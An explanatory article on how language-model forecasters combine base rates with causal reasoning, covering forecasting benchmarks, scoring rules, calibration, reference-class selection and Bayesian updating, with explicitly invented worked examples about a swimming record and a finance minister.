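# How language model forecasters should balance base rates against causal reasoning

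## Base rates, causal reasoning and how forecasts are scored

A forecasting question asks for the probability that some event will happen by a stated date. Large language models now answer such questions in bulk, and researchers score the answers once the outcomes are known. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger give an example from ForecastBench, the benchmark they run. On 28 September 2025, models had to estimate the probability that the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold the world record for the 400-metre individual medley, in 50-metre pools, a month later.

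A forecaster can estimate a probability by counting past events. If the record passed from one swimmer to another in 6 of the past 300 months (the 6 is invented), the estimated chance that McIntosh keeps it for one more month is 98%.

The other way is to work out what it would take for McIntosh to lose the record. A rival would have to beat her time in a 50-metre pool, at a competition that counts for records, within thirty days. The forecaster therefore checks the competition calendar and the rivals' recent times. The probability that she keeps the record rises to nearly 100% if no suitable competition is scheduled in that period, but drops, perhaps far below 98%, if there is a world championship and a rival is half a second behind.

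A *base rate* is how often events of a given kind have happened among comparable past cases, which are called the *reference class*. *Causal reasoning* means predicting what will happen from what drives a particular case (actors, incentives, mechanisms, schedules). Forecasters also use two older terms, the *outside view* for forecasting from comparable cases and the *inside view* for forecasting from the details of the case at hand.

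Base rates and causal reasoning fail in different ways. A count of the months when the record fell combines months with and without a championship, although that difference matters most. It is also easy to count the wrong event. If McIntosh broke her own record, that month would be counted even though she still held the record. Sometimes there are very few cases to count. In early 2026, Metaculus, a forecasting platform that runs tournaments for AI systems, asked whether OpenAI would file the first papers for a stock market listing before 15 March, but few companies are much like OpenAI and at a similar stage.

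Causal reasoning has the opposite weakness. A fluent writer can find a plausible path to almost any event, but the path doesn't show how often such events happen. For example, a rival in good form is only weak evidence that a record will change hands, because there was probably such a rival in most of the 294 months when it didn't. A forecaster who relies only on the story can easily give a 20% probability to something that happens 2% of the time.

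A forecaster who uses both must still decide how far the details of the case should move the forecast from the base rate. That depends on the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if the event will happen than if it will not. If a rival's good form is about as common before quiet months as before record-breaking ones, its ratio is near 1 and it should barely move the forecast. A forecast shows *principled integration* if it weights the base rate and the case evidence by how informative each is and counts nothing twice. It is difficult to tell whether language models do this.

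### How a language model arrives at a probability

A language model learns many rough frequencies and causal stories from text that stops at some date, the *training cutoff*, and it learns nothing about later events. The cutoff is approximate. Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *ForecastBench* that developers usually estimate it from the date range of the main training data, and that later rounds of training may add newer facts. This is a problem for a *backtest*, a test on questions that have already resolved, in which the model may use only information from before the forecast date. If later information reaches the model, which is called *leakage*, the test measures memory as well as foresight. *ForecastBench* therefore uses only questions whose answers nobody knows yet.

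To bring the model up to date, its developers wrap it in a *harness*, a program that first runs searches, then fills in the prompt, runs the model several times and combines the results. Metaculus's own simple bots mostly use one news service, AskNews, and paste its summary into the prompt. Entrants often do more. The maker of GreeneiBot2 says it runs several search tools in parallel and takes screenshots of the web pages that will decide the question. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the company Cassi AI has a system that breaks the question into sub-questions, writes search queries for them, and filters the results by relevance and recency.

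For yes-or-no questions, Metaculus then prompts its own bots to answer as a professional forecaster in a job interview. The prompt contains the question, the background, the exact resolution criteria, the news summary and today's date. Before answering, the model has to write down the time left, the outcome if nothing changed, a scenario that ends in No, and a scenario that ends in Yes. It then writes a *rationale*, the reasons for its forecast. The prompt includes a reminder at this step that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo because the world mostly changes slowly. The model's last line is a probability in per cent.

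That prompt uses both approaches to some extent. The two scenarios require causal reasoning, and the status quo is a rough substitute for the outside view. It is only rough because "nothing changes" is one possible outcome, while a base rate is how often that outcome has occurred, and the prompt has no instruction to pick a reference class or count past cases. Its only guidance on weighing the scenarios against the status quo is the phrase "extra weight". The model generates the final number as more text, and nothing in the procedure guarantees that the number follows from the reasons before it.

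The same model gives different forecasts on different attempts, so most harnesses ask it several times, or ask several models, and aggregate the answers, often by taking the median. If five attempts give 4%, 6%, 7%, 9% and 40%, the median is 7% while the mean is about 13%. The median therefore limits the effect of one extreme forecast, which helps if that forecast came from a far-fetched story but hurts if that attempt was the only one to find the decisive fact. Cassi's system instead has another language model read the reasoning of the whole group and produce the final forecast. Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) reports that most winning bots aggregate, then adjust the result for known biases and keep it between a minimum and a maximum.

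### Scoring rules

Write *f* for the forecast, between 0 and 1, and *o* for the outcome, 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. The **Brier score** is the squared difference, averaged over all *N* questions:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*f* − *o*)²

Lower Brier scores are better. A forecast of 15% scores 0.0225 if the event does not happen and 0.7225 if it does. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

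The **log score** depends only on the probability *p* that the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. Written as a penalty, it is −ln *p*, and lower is again better. (Metaculus drops the minus sign, so that higher is better.) It penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* compares forecasts of 99% and 99.9%. If the event happens, the penalty for the 99.9% forecast is lower by 0.009, but if it does not, the penalty is 6.9 instead of 4.6. The Brier penalty for the same mistake rises only from 0.980 to 0.998. A forecast of 0% for something that then happens has an infinite log penalty, so the forecaster's average stays infinite however good the later forecasts are. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from a contest to predict solar flares. The Korean Space Weather Agency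 had a slightly better Brier score than Trinity College Dublin, 0.184 against 0.193, but an infinite log penalty against Trinity's 0.587. Metaculus prevents infinite penalties on yes-or-no questions by accepting only forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9%.

For rare events, the choice between the Brier score and the log score matters a good deal. If the true chance is 1% and the forecaster says 0.1%, that tenfold error adds about 0.00008 to the expected Brier loss, which is too small to notice, and about 0.014 to the expected log loss.

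Both are *proper scoring rules*: the expected score is best when the forecaster states its true probability. In fact both are strictly proper, meaning that no other forecast does equally well. For the Brier score a line of algebra is enough. If the event has probability *p*, the expected penalty for saying *f* is

*p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*² = (*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The last term does not depend on the forecast, and the squared term is smallest at *f* = *p*. A rule without this property can reward dishonest forecasts. Metaculus gives the example of forecasting whether a fair die will land on six, under the naive rule "your score is the probability you gave to what happened". The honest forecast, 17%, scores 0.72 on average, while a forecast of 5% scores 0.80. A model trained or selected on that rule would learn to exaggerate, which would look much like neglect of base rates.

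The **Brier Index** puts the Brier score on a friendlier scale:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

Perfect foresight scores 100 on the index, always saying 50% scores 50, and being certain and wrong every time scores 0. The score is not the percentage of correct answers. In *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds give the example of a forecaster who says 51% for everything that happens and 49% for everything that does not, and so is always on the right side of 50% but scores 51. The researchers first wrote that the index was strictly proper, like the Brier score, but corrected this in March 2026 after readers objected. On a single question, the index depends only on the distance between forecast and outcome, so the best strategy is to say 0% or 100%. With ten independent questions, the best strategy is already very close to honest forecasting,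 and ForecastBench uses hundreds. ForecastBench also takes the square root only after averaging the Brier scores, so models rank in the same order on both measures.

### Calibration and discrimination

A forecaster has good *calibration* when stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that events given a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. *Discrimination* is how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that do not. A forecaster can have perfect calibration and no discrimination, or the reverse.

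If 150 of 1,000 questions resolve yes, a forecaster who says 15% every time is perfectly calibrated. The Brier score is 0.15 × 0.7225 + 0.85 × 0.0225 = 0.1275, which follows from the formula *q*(1 − *q*) that *PredictaBoard* (2025) gives for always predicting the overall share *q*. But these forecasts don't distinguish the questions that resolve yes from those that resolve no, and the forecaster could make them without reading the questions.

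Resin (2026), in *Calibration in Context*, reviews a way to take the score apart that goes back to weather forecasting:

mean score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Uncertainty is the score a forecaster would get by giving the overall frequency as the forecast for every question. Here it is 0.1275, and it is the same for everyone who answers these questions. Four invented forecasters show how the other terms work.

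| Forecasts on the 1,000 questions | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Brier score | Brier Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% on all | 0.1225 | 0 | 0.2500 | 50.0 |
| 15% on all | 0 | 0 | 0.1275 | 64.3 |
| 60% on 100 questions, of which 60 happen; 10% on 900, of which 90 happen | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.1050 | 67.6 |
| 90% on the same 100; 10% on the same 900 | 0.0090 | 0.0225 | 0.1140 | 66.2 |

Knowing the overall frequency adds 14 points to the Brier Index. Picking out a hundred questions that are four times as likely as average to resolve yes adds about 3 more. A respectable score is therefore weak evidence of insight into particular cases, unless someone also reports the constant forecast's score. The forecaster in the last row is visibly overconfident but still scores better than the perfectly calibrated one who gives every question 15%.

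Resin reports a case from image recognition in which better calibration came with much worse predictions. One method of adjusting classifiers' probabilities cut miscalibration, measured class by class, by more than 90% on a standard set of images in 100 categories. But the share of images labelled correctly fell from 77.5% to 48.3%, and the Brier score more than doubled. A comparison based on calibration error alone would have favoured the adjusted version.

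Calibration alone therefore cannot prove good reasoning. Discrimination is better evidence, but it isn't proof either. The forecaster in the third row could have earned the same scores by understanding what caused the outcomes in those hundred cases or just by noticing that the cases belonged to a reference class with a 60% base rate.

### ForecastBench and FutureEval

Two standing tests supply much of the evidence on how models forecast. Both put questions to the models before anyone knows the answers.

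The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which issues 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks. Half are *dataset questions*, which a program generates from recurring data series, including share prices, economic indicators, counts of riots and protests, and Wikipedia tables such as swimming records. The other half are *market questions*, which come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. These are often about one-off events, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. The overall score gives the two halves equal weight. Since models enter at different times and face different questions, the institute adjusts each Brier score for the question's difficulty. It estimates the difficulty of a market question from the error of the *crowd price*, the probability that the market or platform showed when the forecast was due. The institute compares the models with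 a group of superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier tournaments.

The institute holds that dataset questions suit looking things up and establishing base rates, while market questions often need judgment about novel events. This is only roughly right. The McIntosh question, for example, is a dataset question, but the best evidence on it may well be a competition calendar rather than a base rate.

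For market questions in ForecastBench's main "tournament" ranking, models see a crowd price in the prompt. Dominus (2026) notes in *The Copier Line* that this price is ten days old by the time forecasts are due. A model can do well by repeating it, without using base rates or causal reasoning. Dominus also found that the published index drifts as the pool of questions changes. The superforecasters' index value fell 4.7 points in four months, although their forecasts, made in 2024, had not changed. Index values from different dates are therefore not comparable.

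Metaculus's FutureEval has a ranking of models and a series of bot tournaments. For the ranking, Metaculus runs all major models on most of its open questions with one simple, fixed prompt, so the harness stays the same and only the model varies. It counts only forecasts from the first year of a model's use, because accuracy tends to worsen as training data ages. In the tournaments, which last about four months, outside developers enter bots with any harness they like. The spring 2026 tournament had 173 bots and 297 scored questions, which were yes-or-no, multiple-choice or numeric. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions, with their forecasts hidden from the bots, and Metaculus compared their combined forecast with that of the ten best bots. The tournaments use *peer scores*, the average difference between a forecaster's log score and everyone else's on the same question,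 times 100. Because peer scores measure skill relative to the field, knowing a base rate doesn't raise a bot's score if all the other bots start from it too.

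## Choosing comparable cases and computing a starting probability

Suppose a forecaster is asked whether a country's finance minister will leave office within the next 90 days. The minister and all the numbers about her are invented. The forecaster can compute a starting probability in six steps: restate the resolution criteria, list candidate reference classes, count the events and the *exposure* (the time during which they could have happened), convert the count to the question's time window, adjust for small samples, and reconcile classes that give different probabilities.

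### Restating the question

The question's resolution criteria determine which past departures count. A minister who moves to the foreign ministry has left the finance ministry but not the government, and one who resigns may stay on as caretaker for months. If the question counts only exits from the cabinet, and 15 of 40 recorded departures were moves to another cabinet post, the base rate drops by more than a third.

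*Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a set of replayable environments for testing and training forecasting agents, puts this step at the top of its prompt and warns that a forecast of the wrong quantity "scores zero however sound the reasoning". *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of eleven Metaculus analyses, reports that one bot lost 80 points on a single question because it mixed up units. It also describes bots that mistook open questions for resolved ones and submitted near-certain forecasts.

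### The reference class problem

The minister belongs to many classes, including finance ministers in general, ministers of any kind in her country, finance ministers in a coalition crisis, and politicians over sixty. Each class has its own departure rate, and the counts don't show which rate applies to her. Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. *Distributional Reference Class Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth With Multiple Reference Variables* (Theising, 2024) traces it to the logician John Venn, whose example was a fifty-year-old Englishman with consumption. His remaining life expectancy depends on whether one counts him among all men, Englishmen of at least fifty, or consumptive patients. Choosing the most specific class doesn't help, because a class that matches the man in every respect contains only him.

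Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the reference class problem affects all the main theories of probability, though people often treat it as a difficulty only for those who define probability as a frequency. He treats conditional probability as the basic notion. On his view, we can give the probability that the minister leaves *given that* she is a finance minister in a coalition crisis, but not a single probability that holds however we describe her.

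*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues that the reference class problem "is not actually a problem". Different methods of prediction are calibrated on different sets of events, so a forecaster should pick a method that is calibrated on the sets that matter for its task. This works well for a model that faces hundreds of questions, because its developer can check which way of choosing reference classes would have worked on past questions. It helps less with a single important question, and the paper acknowledges that calibration is too much to hope for across a handful of high-stakes decisions.

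### Wide and narrow classes

Narrowing a reference class removes cases that differ in important ways from the one being forecast, but it may leave so few cases that the rate is mostly due to chance. In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed a way to correct expert forecasts. The forecaster chooses a reference class, finds the distribution of its outcomes, and asks an expert to predict the case at hand. The forecaster then estimates how accurate such predictions usually are and moves the expert's prediction towards the class average, moving it further if they are less accurate. Kahneman and Tversky's only guidance on choosing the class was to use similar cases, as Theising, Wied and Ziggel (2022) point out in *Reference Class Selection in Similarity-Based Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth*.

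Theising, Wied and Ziggel used data to test ways of choosing comparable cases. To forecast a company's sales growth, they found past companies that resembled it on one measure, such as operating margin (operating profit as a share of sales), and used those companies' subsequent growth. They built a separate class around each company, because a company near the edge of a fixed group may have closer neighbours in the next group. If the classes are suitable, a company's actual growth should fall in the bottom tenth of its class's outcomes about a tenth of the time, and likewise for every other tenth. On records of 21,808 US firms from 1950 to 2019, past operating margins worked particularly well for choosing classes. Theising then combined several measures, used statistics to reduce them to fewer, and improved the results by 38% to 71%, depending on how far ahead the forecast looked. He required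 at least 20 members in every class.

The test checks only calibration, so a class of all firms would also come close to passing if growth rates were stable over time, even though it can't separate fast growers from slow ones. Few forecasting questions have 300,000 past observations. The approach is still worth copying on a smaller scale, by choosing traits that predicted outcomes in the past, which may not be the traits that make two cases look alike.

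For the minister, the forecaster keeps two classes: finance ministers in similar countries, and finance ministers in a coalition crisis.

### Counting events and converting to the time window

The wide class has 40 departures in 200 minister-years. Those years need to include time served by ministers who are still in office, because leaving that time out would make departures look more frequent than they are. Dividing the departures by the number of ministers would also be a mistake. If 50 people held the post, the result would be 80%, which is the share who have left so far, over terms of all lengths, rather than a yearly rate.

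Cases can also drop out of the records. In the company data, Theising and colleagues report survival rates of 97% after one year and 48% after ten. A base rate for ten-year growth therefore describes only the survivors, and a forecaster who applies it to a company that may fail will be too optimistic.

Forty departures in 200 years make 0.2 a year. If λ is the yearly rate and *t* the length of the window in years, the probability of at least one departure is

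1 − exp(−λ*t*) = 1 − exp(−0.2 × 90/365) = 4.8%

The term exp(−λ*t*) is the probability that nothing happens during the window, assuming the risk is the same every day. Multiplying 0.2 × 90/365 gives 4.9%, which is close enough here, but over five years multiplication gives 100%, while the formula gives 63%.

A model that skips the conversion makes a much bigger error. It would forecast 18%, the probability of a departure within a year, which is nearly four times the right figure for 90 days but looks reasonable in a rationale. The probability also falls as the window shrinks. With 30 days left and the minister still in office, the same rate gives 1.6%.

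The risk is rarely constant, of course. Ministers tend to go after elections, failed budgets and reshuffles, so a 90-day window with an election in it needs a count from similar windows. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, use a prompt that makes the model consider several windows before it answers. Their example is a company that might go bankrupt. A forecaster who says 40% for the next twelve months might say 10% for the next three, but 25% could also be right if the danger is concentrated in the near term. (A constant rate would give 12%.)

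Separate estimates for different time windows can contradict each other, since the probability of a departure within 30 days can't be higher than the probability within 90. In *From Detection To Anticipation* (2026), a speech model that predicted the onset of stuttering with a separate output for each window gave contradictory estimates on 68.9% of audio frames. A version that estimated the risk at each step and calculated every window from those estimates could not produce such contradictions. This was not a language model, but a forecasting harness can use the same remedy by asking for one rate, or one schedule of rates, and computing each window's probability in code.

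### Adjusting for small samples

For the narrow class, the forecaster finds 20 coalition crises and looks at the 90 days after each one began. The finance minister left in 6 of them, or 30%. The windows are already the right length, so this rate needs no conversion. But with only 20 cases, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 15% to about 52%. The wide class gives a much more precise estimate, roughly 3.5% to 6.5%, but it consists mostly of ministers who were not in a crisis.

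*Shrinkage* is a compromise between the two rates. The forecaster adds some imaginary cases to the narrow class and assumes that they turned out at the wide class's rate. With 20 imaginary cases, that means 20 × 4.8%, or 0.96 of a departure:

(6 + 0.96) / (20 + 20) = 17%

The number of imaginary cases is the weight given to the wide class, and it depends on how much the forecaster thinks narrow classes differ from one another. If ministers in a crisis, ministers with a failed budget and ministers in an election year all leave at about the same rate, an odd result in one small class is probably luck, so the weight should be high. The middle column below shows the spread in true rates that each weight implies, assuming the rates follow a beta distribution, the usual choice for this calculation.

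| Weight of the wide class | Typical distance of a narrow class's true rate from 4.8% | Starting probability |
|---|---|---|
| 5 cases | 9 percentage points | 25% |
| 20 cases | 5 percentage points | 17% |
| 80 cases | 2 percentage points | 10% |

A forecaster with data on several kinds of trouble can measure this spread and derive the weight from it. Otherwise the weight is a judgement, and the answers in the table range from 10% to 25% depending on the weight chosen. A weight below 20 may be reasonable here, because anyone would expect a coalition crisis to raise the risk even without seeing the counts. But the 20 windows may not be independent. If they came from only eight governments, some of which went through several crises, they contain less information than 20 separate cases, and the wide class deserves more weight.

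Shrinkage is most useful when the count is zero. If no minister had left in the 20 windows, the raw rate would be 0%, and a forecast of 0% would receive an infinite log penalty if a minister then left. The same formula gives 0.96/40, or 2.4%.

### Reconciling classes that disagree

The 17% already includes both classes, so averaging it with the 4.8% would count the wide class twice. Averaging makes more sense for classes that overlap without either containing the other. Suppose ministers of every kind in this country left in 11% of comparable windows. The forecaster has no count for the overlap, finance ministers of this country in a coalition crisis, because such cases have hardly ever occurred. Averaging 17% and 11% gives 14%.

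One reason to average is that, under the Brier score, an average of several forecasts never does worse than those forecasts do on average. If the minister stays, forecasts of 17% and 11% score 0.0289 and 0.0121, which averages 0.0205, while their average of 14% scores 0.0196. The gain is tiny here but grows with the square of the disagreement. The average can still do worse than the best class, so a forecaster with good reason to trust one class should give it more weight. Each added class also helps less when the classes share cases, and five classes that all contain the same few resignations are closer to one piece of evidence than to five.

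If the forecaster has no such cross-cutting class, the starting probability remains 17%. That figure already reflects the crisis, so using the crisis again when adjusting for the details of the case would count it twice.

### The dispute over the term "outside view"

Many forecasters would call all of this "taking the outside view". Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo "Outside View"*, wants them to stop using the term. He argues that it originally meant forecasting from a reference class, but people now apply it to many other things, including extrapolating a trend, averaging several methods, deferring to experts or markets, correcting for a suspected bias, distrusting claims because they sound weird, and citing a "prior" that comes from intuition. He lists one model of when advanced AI will arrive both among the things people call the outside view and among those they call the inside view. He guesses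 that only about a fifth of uses involve a reference class.

Kokotajlo's main worry is that people take the evidence that counting comparable cases improves forecasts and use it to support practices that nobody has tested in the same way. For instance, someone who suspects a bias towards high estimates may lower a forecast "on the outside view" but choose the size of the correction by feel. Kokotajlo likes reference classes and sees a use for everything else on the list, but he wants people to name the method they are using. He reserves the word "analogy" for comparisons with few cases or looser similarities.

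Some readers defended the term "outside view" in reviews below the post. One wrote that people also misuse "truth" and "entropy", and that remembering to take the outside view had often improved their predictions. This reviewer preferred the milder rule of asking what someone means by the term. Another found a real distinction between the two lists, that one looks at patterns and the other at mechanisms, and saw no need to assume that either is better. Kokotajlo called the milder rule very sensible but stood by his original advice. He sees no good evidence that whatever connects the practices makes them similarly trustworthy.

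The milder rule works in conversation, where a listener can ask for clarification, but less well in a prompt. A response can satisfy the instruction "take the outside view" with only a remark that such events are rare, so it is safer to ask for a named reference class, a count of past events, and the number of cases or length of time that the count covers.

### How models get the starting probability wrong

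Current models can do the arithmetic easily, but they may make up the counts that go into it. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) tests common kinds of prompt, including one that asks in how many of 100 similar cases the event would occur and one that asks for the historical frequency of similar events. Neither supplies any data, so the model has to produce a number from memory, and it may never have learned the relevant figures. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) explains that models seldom get frequently mentioned facts wrong, such as Einstein's birthday, but make errors on arbitrary facts that were rare or absent in training. The departure rate of finance ministers in coalition crises is probably such a fact. Even when a model counts real cases from memory, it is likely to recall the dramatic resignations and miss the quiet quarters in which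 nobody left, which inflates the rate.

A harness can guard against this by having the model search for cases and list them with names and dates, then using code to calculate the base rate. Anyone can then check the cases, which isn't possible with a bare "historically about 15%". There is some weak evidence that this helps. *AI forecasting in 2026* summarizes a Metaculus survey of bot makers from autumn 2025, in which 40% of the top fifteen winners said they calculated base rates explicitly and rigorously, against 7% in the bottom half. About a third of the winners looked up similar questions that had already resolved, and none of the non-winners did. However, the survey had only 39 respondents, and bot makers who calculate base rates carefully are probably careful in other ways that could explain their results.

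Even with real counts, a model can choose the class to fit a conclusion. A model that has just read alarming news about the minister can cite the 30%, while one that leans towards No can cite the 4.8%, and both figures are genuine base rates. Humans have the same problem. Theising and colleagues criticize earlier forecasting studies in which people picked the similar cases themselves, because the cases that come to mind most easily tend to be included. One precaution is to have a separate run of the model list the classes from the question alone, without any news, and to keep every listed class in the calculation.

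A subtler mistake is to treat the share of questions that resolve No across a whole platform as the base rate for a particular event. Of 1,499 questions that Bosse and colleagues generated automatically, 29.1% resolved Yes, as do about 30% of yes-or-no questions on Metaculus. The models' average forecasts in that study were between 37% and 42%, so shifting every forecast towards No would have brought the average closer to the share that resolved Yes, without any knowledge of the events.

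The platform-wide share is a useful benchmark. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) used the overall share of Yes outcomes as the probability for every question in a set from the prediction market Polymarket, and got a Brier score of 0.216. Four Claude models from 2025, working without search, beat that by only 0.024 to 0.033. But as a starting point for the minister, 30% would be six times the rate for finance ministers in general. The share depends on what people choose to ask, and it combines very different groups of questions. For example, Bosse and colleagues noticed that questions about whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within three months almost always resolved No.

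A programmer built a bot that bets only on No at Polymarket, and it has been losing money, according to Protos' *This bot only bets ‘No’ on Polymarket*. Its maker acknowledged that in the long run it has to buy below 73 cents, which would be the break-even price if 73% of the markets it bets on resolved No. The bot therefore looks for markets where No costs 65 cents or less, but in those markets other traders see a particular reason to expect a Yes.

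## Adding causal evidence without counting it twice

Suppose a newspaper now reports that the finance minister steered a public contract to her brother's company. A forecaster can easily write a causal story in which the opposition demands an inquiry, the coalition partner gets nervous, and the prime minister drops her. The forecaster still has to decide how far that story should move the starting probability, which was 4.8% for finance ministers in general and 17% for those in a coalition crisis.

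### Turning a story into a likelihood ratio

The calculation is simplest in odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so 4.8% means odds of 4.8 to 95.2, or about 1 to 20. *Bayes' rule*, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then needs only one multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

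The forecaster finds the likelihood ratio by comparing how often a report like this would appear if the minister were about to leave with how often it would appear if she were going to stay. Suppose, again with invented figures, that scandal reports appeared in 40% of the past 90-day windows that ended in a departure and in 8% of the others. The ratio is 40/8, or 5. Odds of 1 to 20 become 5 to 20, which is a probability of 20%.

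Counting windows gives the same answer. Out of 1,000 windows, about 48 end in a departure, and 19 of those contain a scandal report. Of the 952 windows in which the minister stays, 76 contain one. The minister therefore leaves in 19 of the 95 windows with a scandal report, or 20%. Most ministers with a scandal report stay in office through the quarter, even though such reports are five times as common in windows that end in a departure as in windows that don't.

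The 8% is harder to estimate than the 40%. A causal story about how scandals bring ministers down leads the forecaster to think about ministers who fell, but the 8% depends on how many ministers who kept their jobs were also in the papers. Searching the news can mislead, because journalists go back over old allegations once a minister resigns. The forecaster should count only reports that came out before the departure.

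A forecaster with data on all these windows could skip the ratio, treat ministers with a scandal as another reference class, and count how many left office. The ratio is more useful when the evidence about scandals comes from a different group, such as ministers of all kinds in other countries. Those ministers may leave office more or less often than finance ministers do, but the ratio still applies if scandals are about as good a warning sign in both groups.

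### Why people neglect base rates

Kahneman and Tversky (1973), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, found that people mostly don't do this by intuition, although psychologists in the 1960s had thought they did something close to it. In one experiment, 171 people read short personality sketches and estimated the probability that each man was an engineer. Half were told that the sketches came from a set of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and the other half that the set had 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. That change should multiply the odds of "engineer" by 5.44 for any sketch, so if the right answer is 50% in the set with 30 engineers, it is 84% in the set with 70. The average answers were 50% and 55%.

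When participants were given no description of a man, the two groups correctly answered with their base rates, 30% and 70%. But after they read about Dick, a man of high ability who was well liked by his colleagues, both groups answered 50%. Kahneman and Tversky had written that sketch to contain no clue about his profession, so its likelihood ratio was 1 and the answers should have stayed at 30% and 70%.

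Expertise doesn't reliably prevent people from neglecting base rates. *Evidential Impact of Base Rates* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) describes a study of 60 doctors and students at Harvard Medical School. They had to estimate the chance that someone who tests positive for a disease has it, given that the disease affects one person in 1,000 and the test wrongly comes out positive in 5% of healthy people. The answer is about 2%, but only 11 of the 60 said so, and almost half said 95%.

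Tversky and Kahneman also found that people pay more attention to some base rates than to others. In their cab problem, 85% of a city's cabs are Green and 15% are Blue. A witness says that the cab in a hit-and-run accident was Blue, and the witness identifies each colour correctly 80% of the time. The odds that the cab was Blue are 15/85 × 80/20, or 12 to 17, which is a probability of 41%. The typical answer was 80%, the same as the witness's accuracy. Another group read that the two companies were the same size but that Green cabs were involved in 85% of accidents. The median answer in that group dropped to 60%, although the arithmetic is identical.

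Tversky and Kahneman call the accident rate a *causal* base rate because people infer from it that Green drivers are reckless, which makes a Green cab more likely to be responsible. They call the share of cabs on the road *incidental* because it gives people no reason to think one company's drivers are more reckless. They cite similar results from Icek Ajzen, who asked people to estimate how likely a student was to have passed an exam. Estimates were 34 percentage points higher when the class had a high pass rate than when it had a low one. The difference was only 12 points when the rate came from a sample for which a researcher had picked mostly students who passed or mostly students who failed. The cab result is less certain because a later study found no difference between the two versions of the problem.

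Tevye Krynski and Joshua Tenenbaum proposed that people reason with a mental model of what causes what, and make mistakes when a statistic doesn't fit into that model. Krynski (2006), in *The Role of Temporal Factors and Prior Knowledge in Causal Learning*, tested this with two versions of a question about breast cancer. In both, 2% of the women had cancer, and most of those would get a positive mammogram. In one version, 6% of women without cancer would also get a positive result. In the other, 6% of women without cancer had a harmless cyst that looks like a tumour on the X-ray. In both versions, the chance that a woman with a positive mammogram has cancer is about 25%.

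When the problem included the cyst, 31 of 79 people answered correctly and 3 neglected the base rate. Without it, 16 of 76 answered correctly and 19 neglected the base rate. Krynski then repeated the test using only statistics, without describing how a cyst affects the X-ray, and including the cyst still raised correct answers from 4 of 29 to 11 of 30. Both improvements are large, but most people still answered incorrectly.

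Both versions stated the base rate of cancer in the same words. They differed only in how they described the false alarms, which one version presented as an unexplained error rate and the other attributed to a cause. A forecaster can do the same with the 8% by asking what else produces scandal reports. Rivals leak stories before a party congress, and newspapers print more of them in an election year, whether or not anyone is about to resign.

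*Effects of causal structure and evidential impact on probabilistic reasoning* contrasts the causal account with a competing explanation, that people judge how strongly evidence supports a conclusion when they should judge how probable the conclusion is. A scandal can be quite strong evidence for a departure and still leave the probability of departure at 20%. If this explanation is right, clarifying the causes will not be enough, and the forecaster will also need to write down the starting rate and do the multiplication.

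### A base rate is the trace of causes

Whether a base rate is causal or incidental depends on how people interpret it, but the rate itself usually has causes. Finance ministers leave in 4.8% of 90-day windows because elections, illnesses, scandals and quarrels with prime ministers happen with a certain frequency, and because ministers stay in office through some of them.

So a model should raise its forecast on news that this minister has a scandal now, not on the general knowledge that scandals often bring down finance ministers, because the 4.8% already includes those departures. A window without a scandal report is also evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 60/92, and it lowers the probability from 4.8% to 3.2%. A model that raises its forecast for every bad sign but never lowers it when the usual bad signs are missing will forecast too high on average.

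The same reasoning shows how a forecaster who starts from the crisis class can count the scandal twice. A probability of 17% is odds of about 1 to 5, so multiplying the odds by 5 raises the probability to about 51%. That is too high if the scandal is part of what defines the crisis. Many coalition crises begin with a scandal about a minister, so the 20 crises in the count already include plenty of scandals, and the 17% already reflects their effect. The ratio of 5 came from windows of every kind, where a scandal is partly a sign of a crisis, and the forecaster already knows there is one.

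The ratio to use is the one among ministers in a crisis. If scandal reports appear in 80% of the crisis windows that end in a departure and 50% of the others, the ratio is 1.6 and the forecast is 25%. In general, each new piece of evidence needs a ratio that takes the earlier pieces as given:

final odds = starting odds × ratio for A × ratio for B given A

With only six departures in the crisis class, the forecaster can't measure the ratio of 1.6 with any confidence, and this is where causal reasoning helps most. Krynski gives an example with two statistical risk factors for breast cancer, stress and being childless. Suppose that being childless raises the risk only by causing stress. Then a doctor who already knows a woman's stress level learns nothing more from the fact that she has no children. But if being childless also causes cancer directly, it remains informative. (He chose the example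 for its structure, not as medicine.)

The ratio for the minister depends on how the scandal would cost her the job. If it threatens her only by breaking up the coalition, and the forecaster already knows how bad relations in the coalition are, the ratio should be near 1. It should be closer to 5 if prosecutors might charge her whatever the coalition does. It could be above 5 if ministers survive scandals only when a united coalition protects them.

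### Several reports from one source

A second newspaper now carries the story. If the forecaster multiplies the odds by 5 again, the probability goes from 20% to 56%. But if the second article is a reprint of the first, it would have appeared whether or not the minister was going to leave, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the forecast should stay at 20%.

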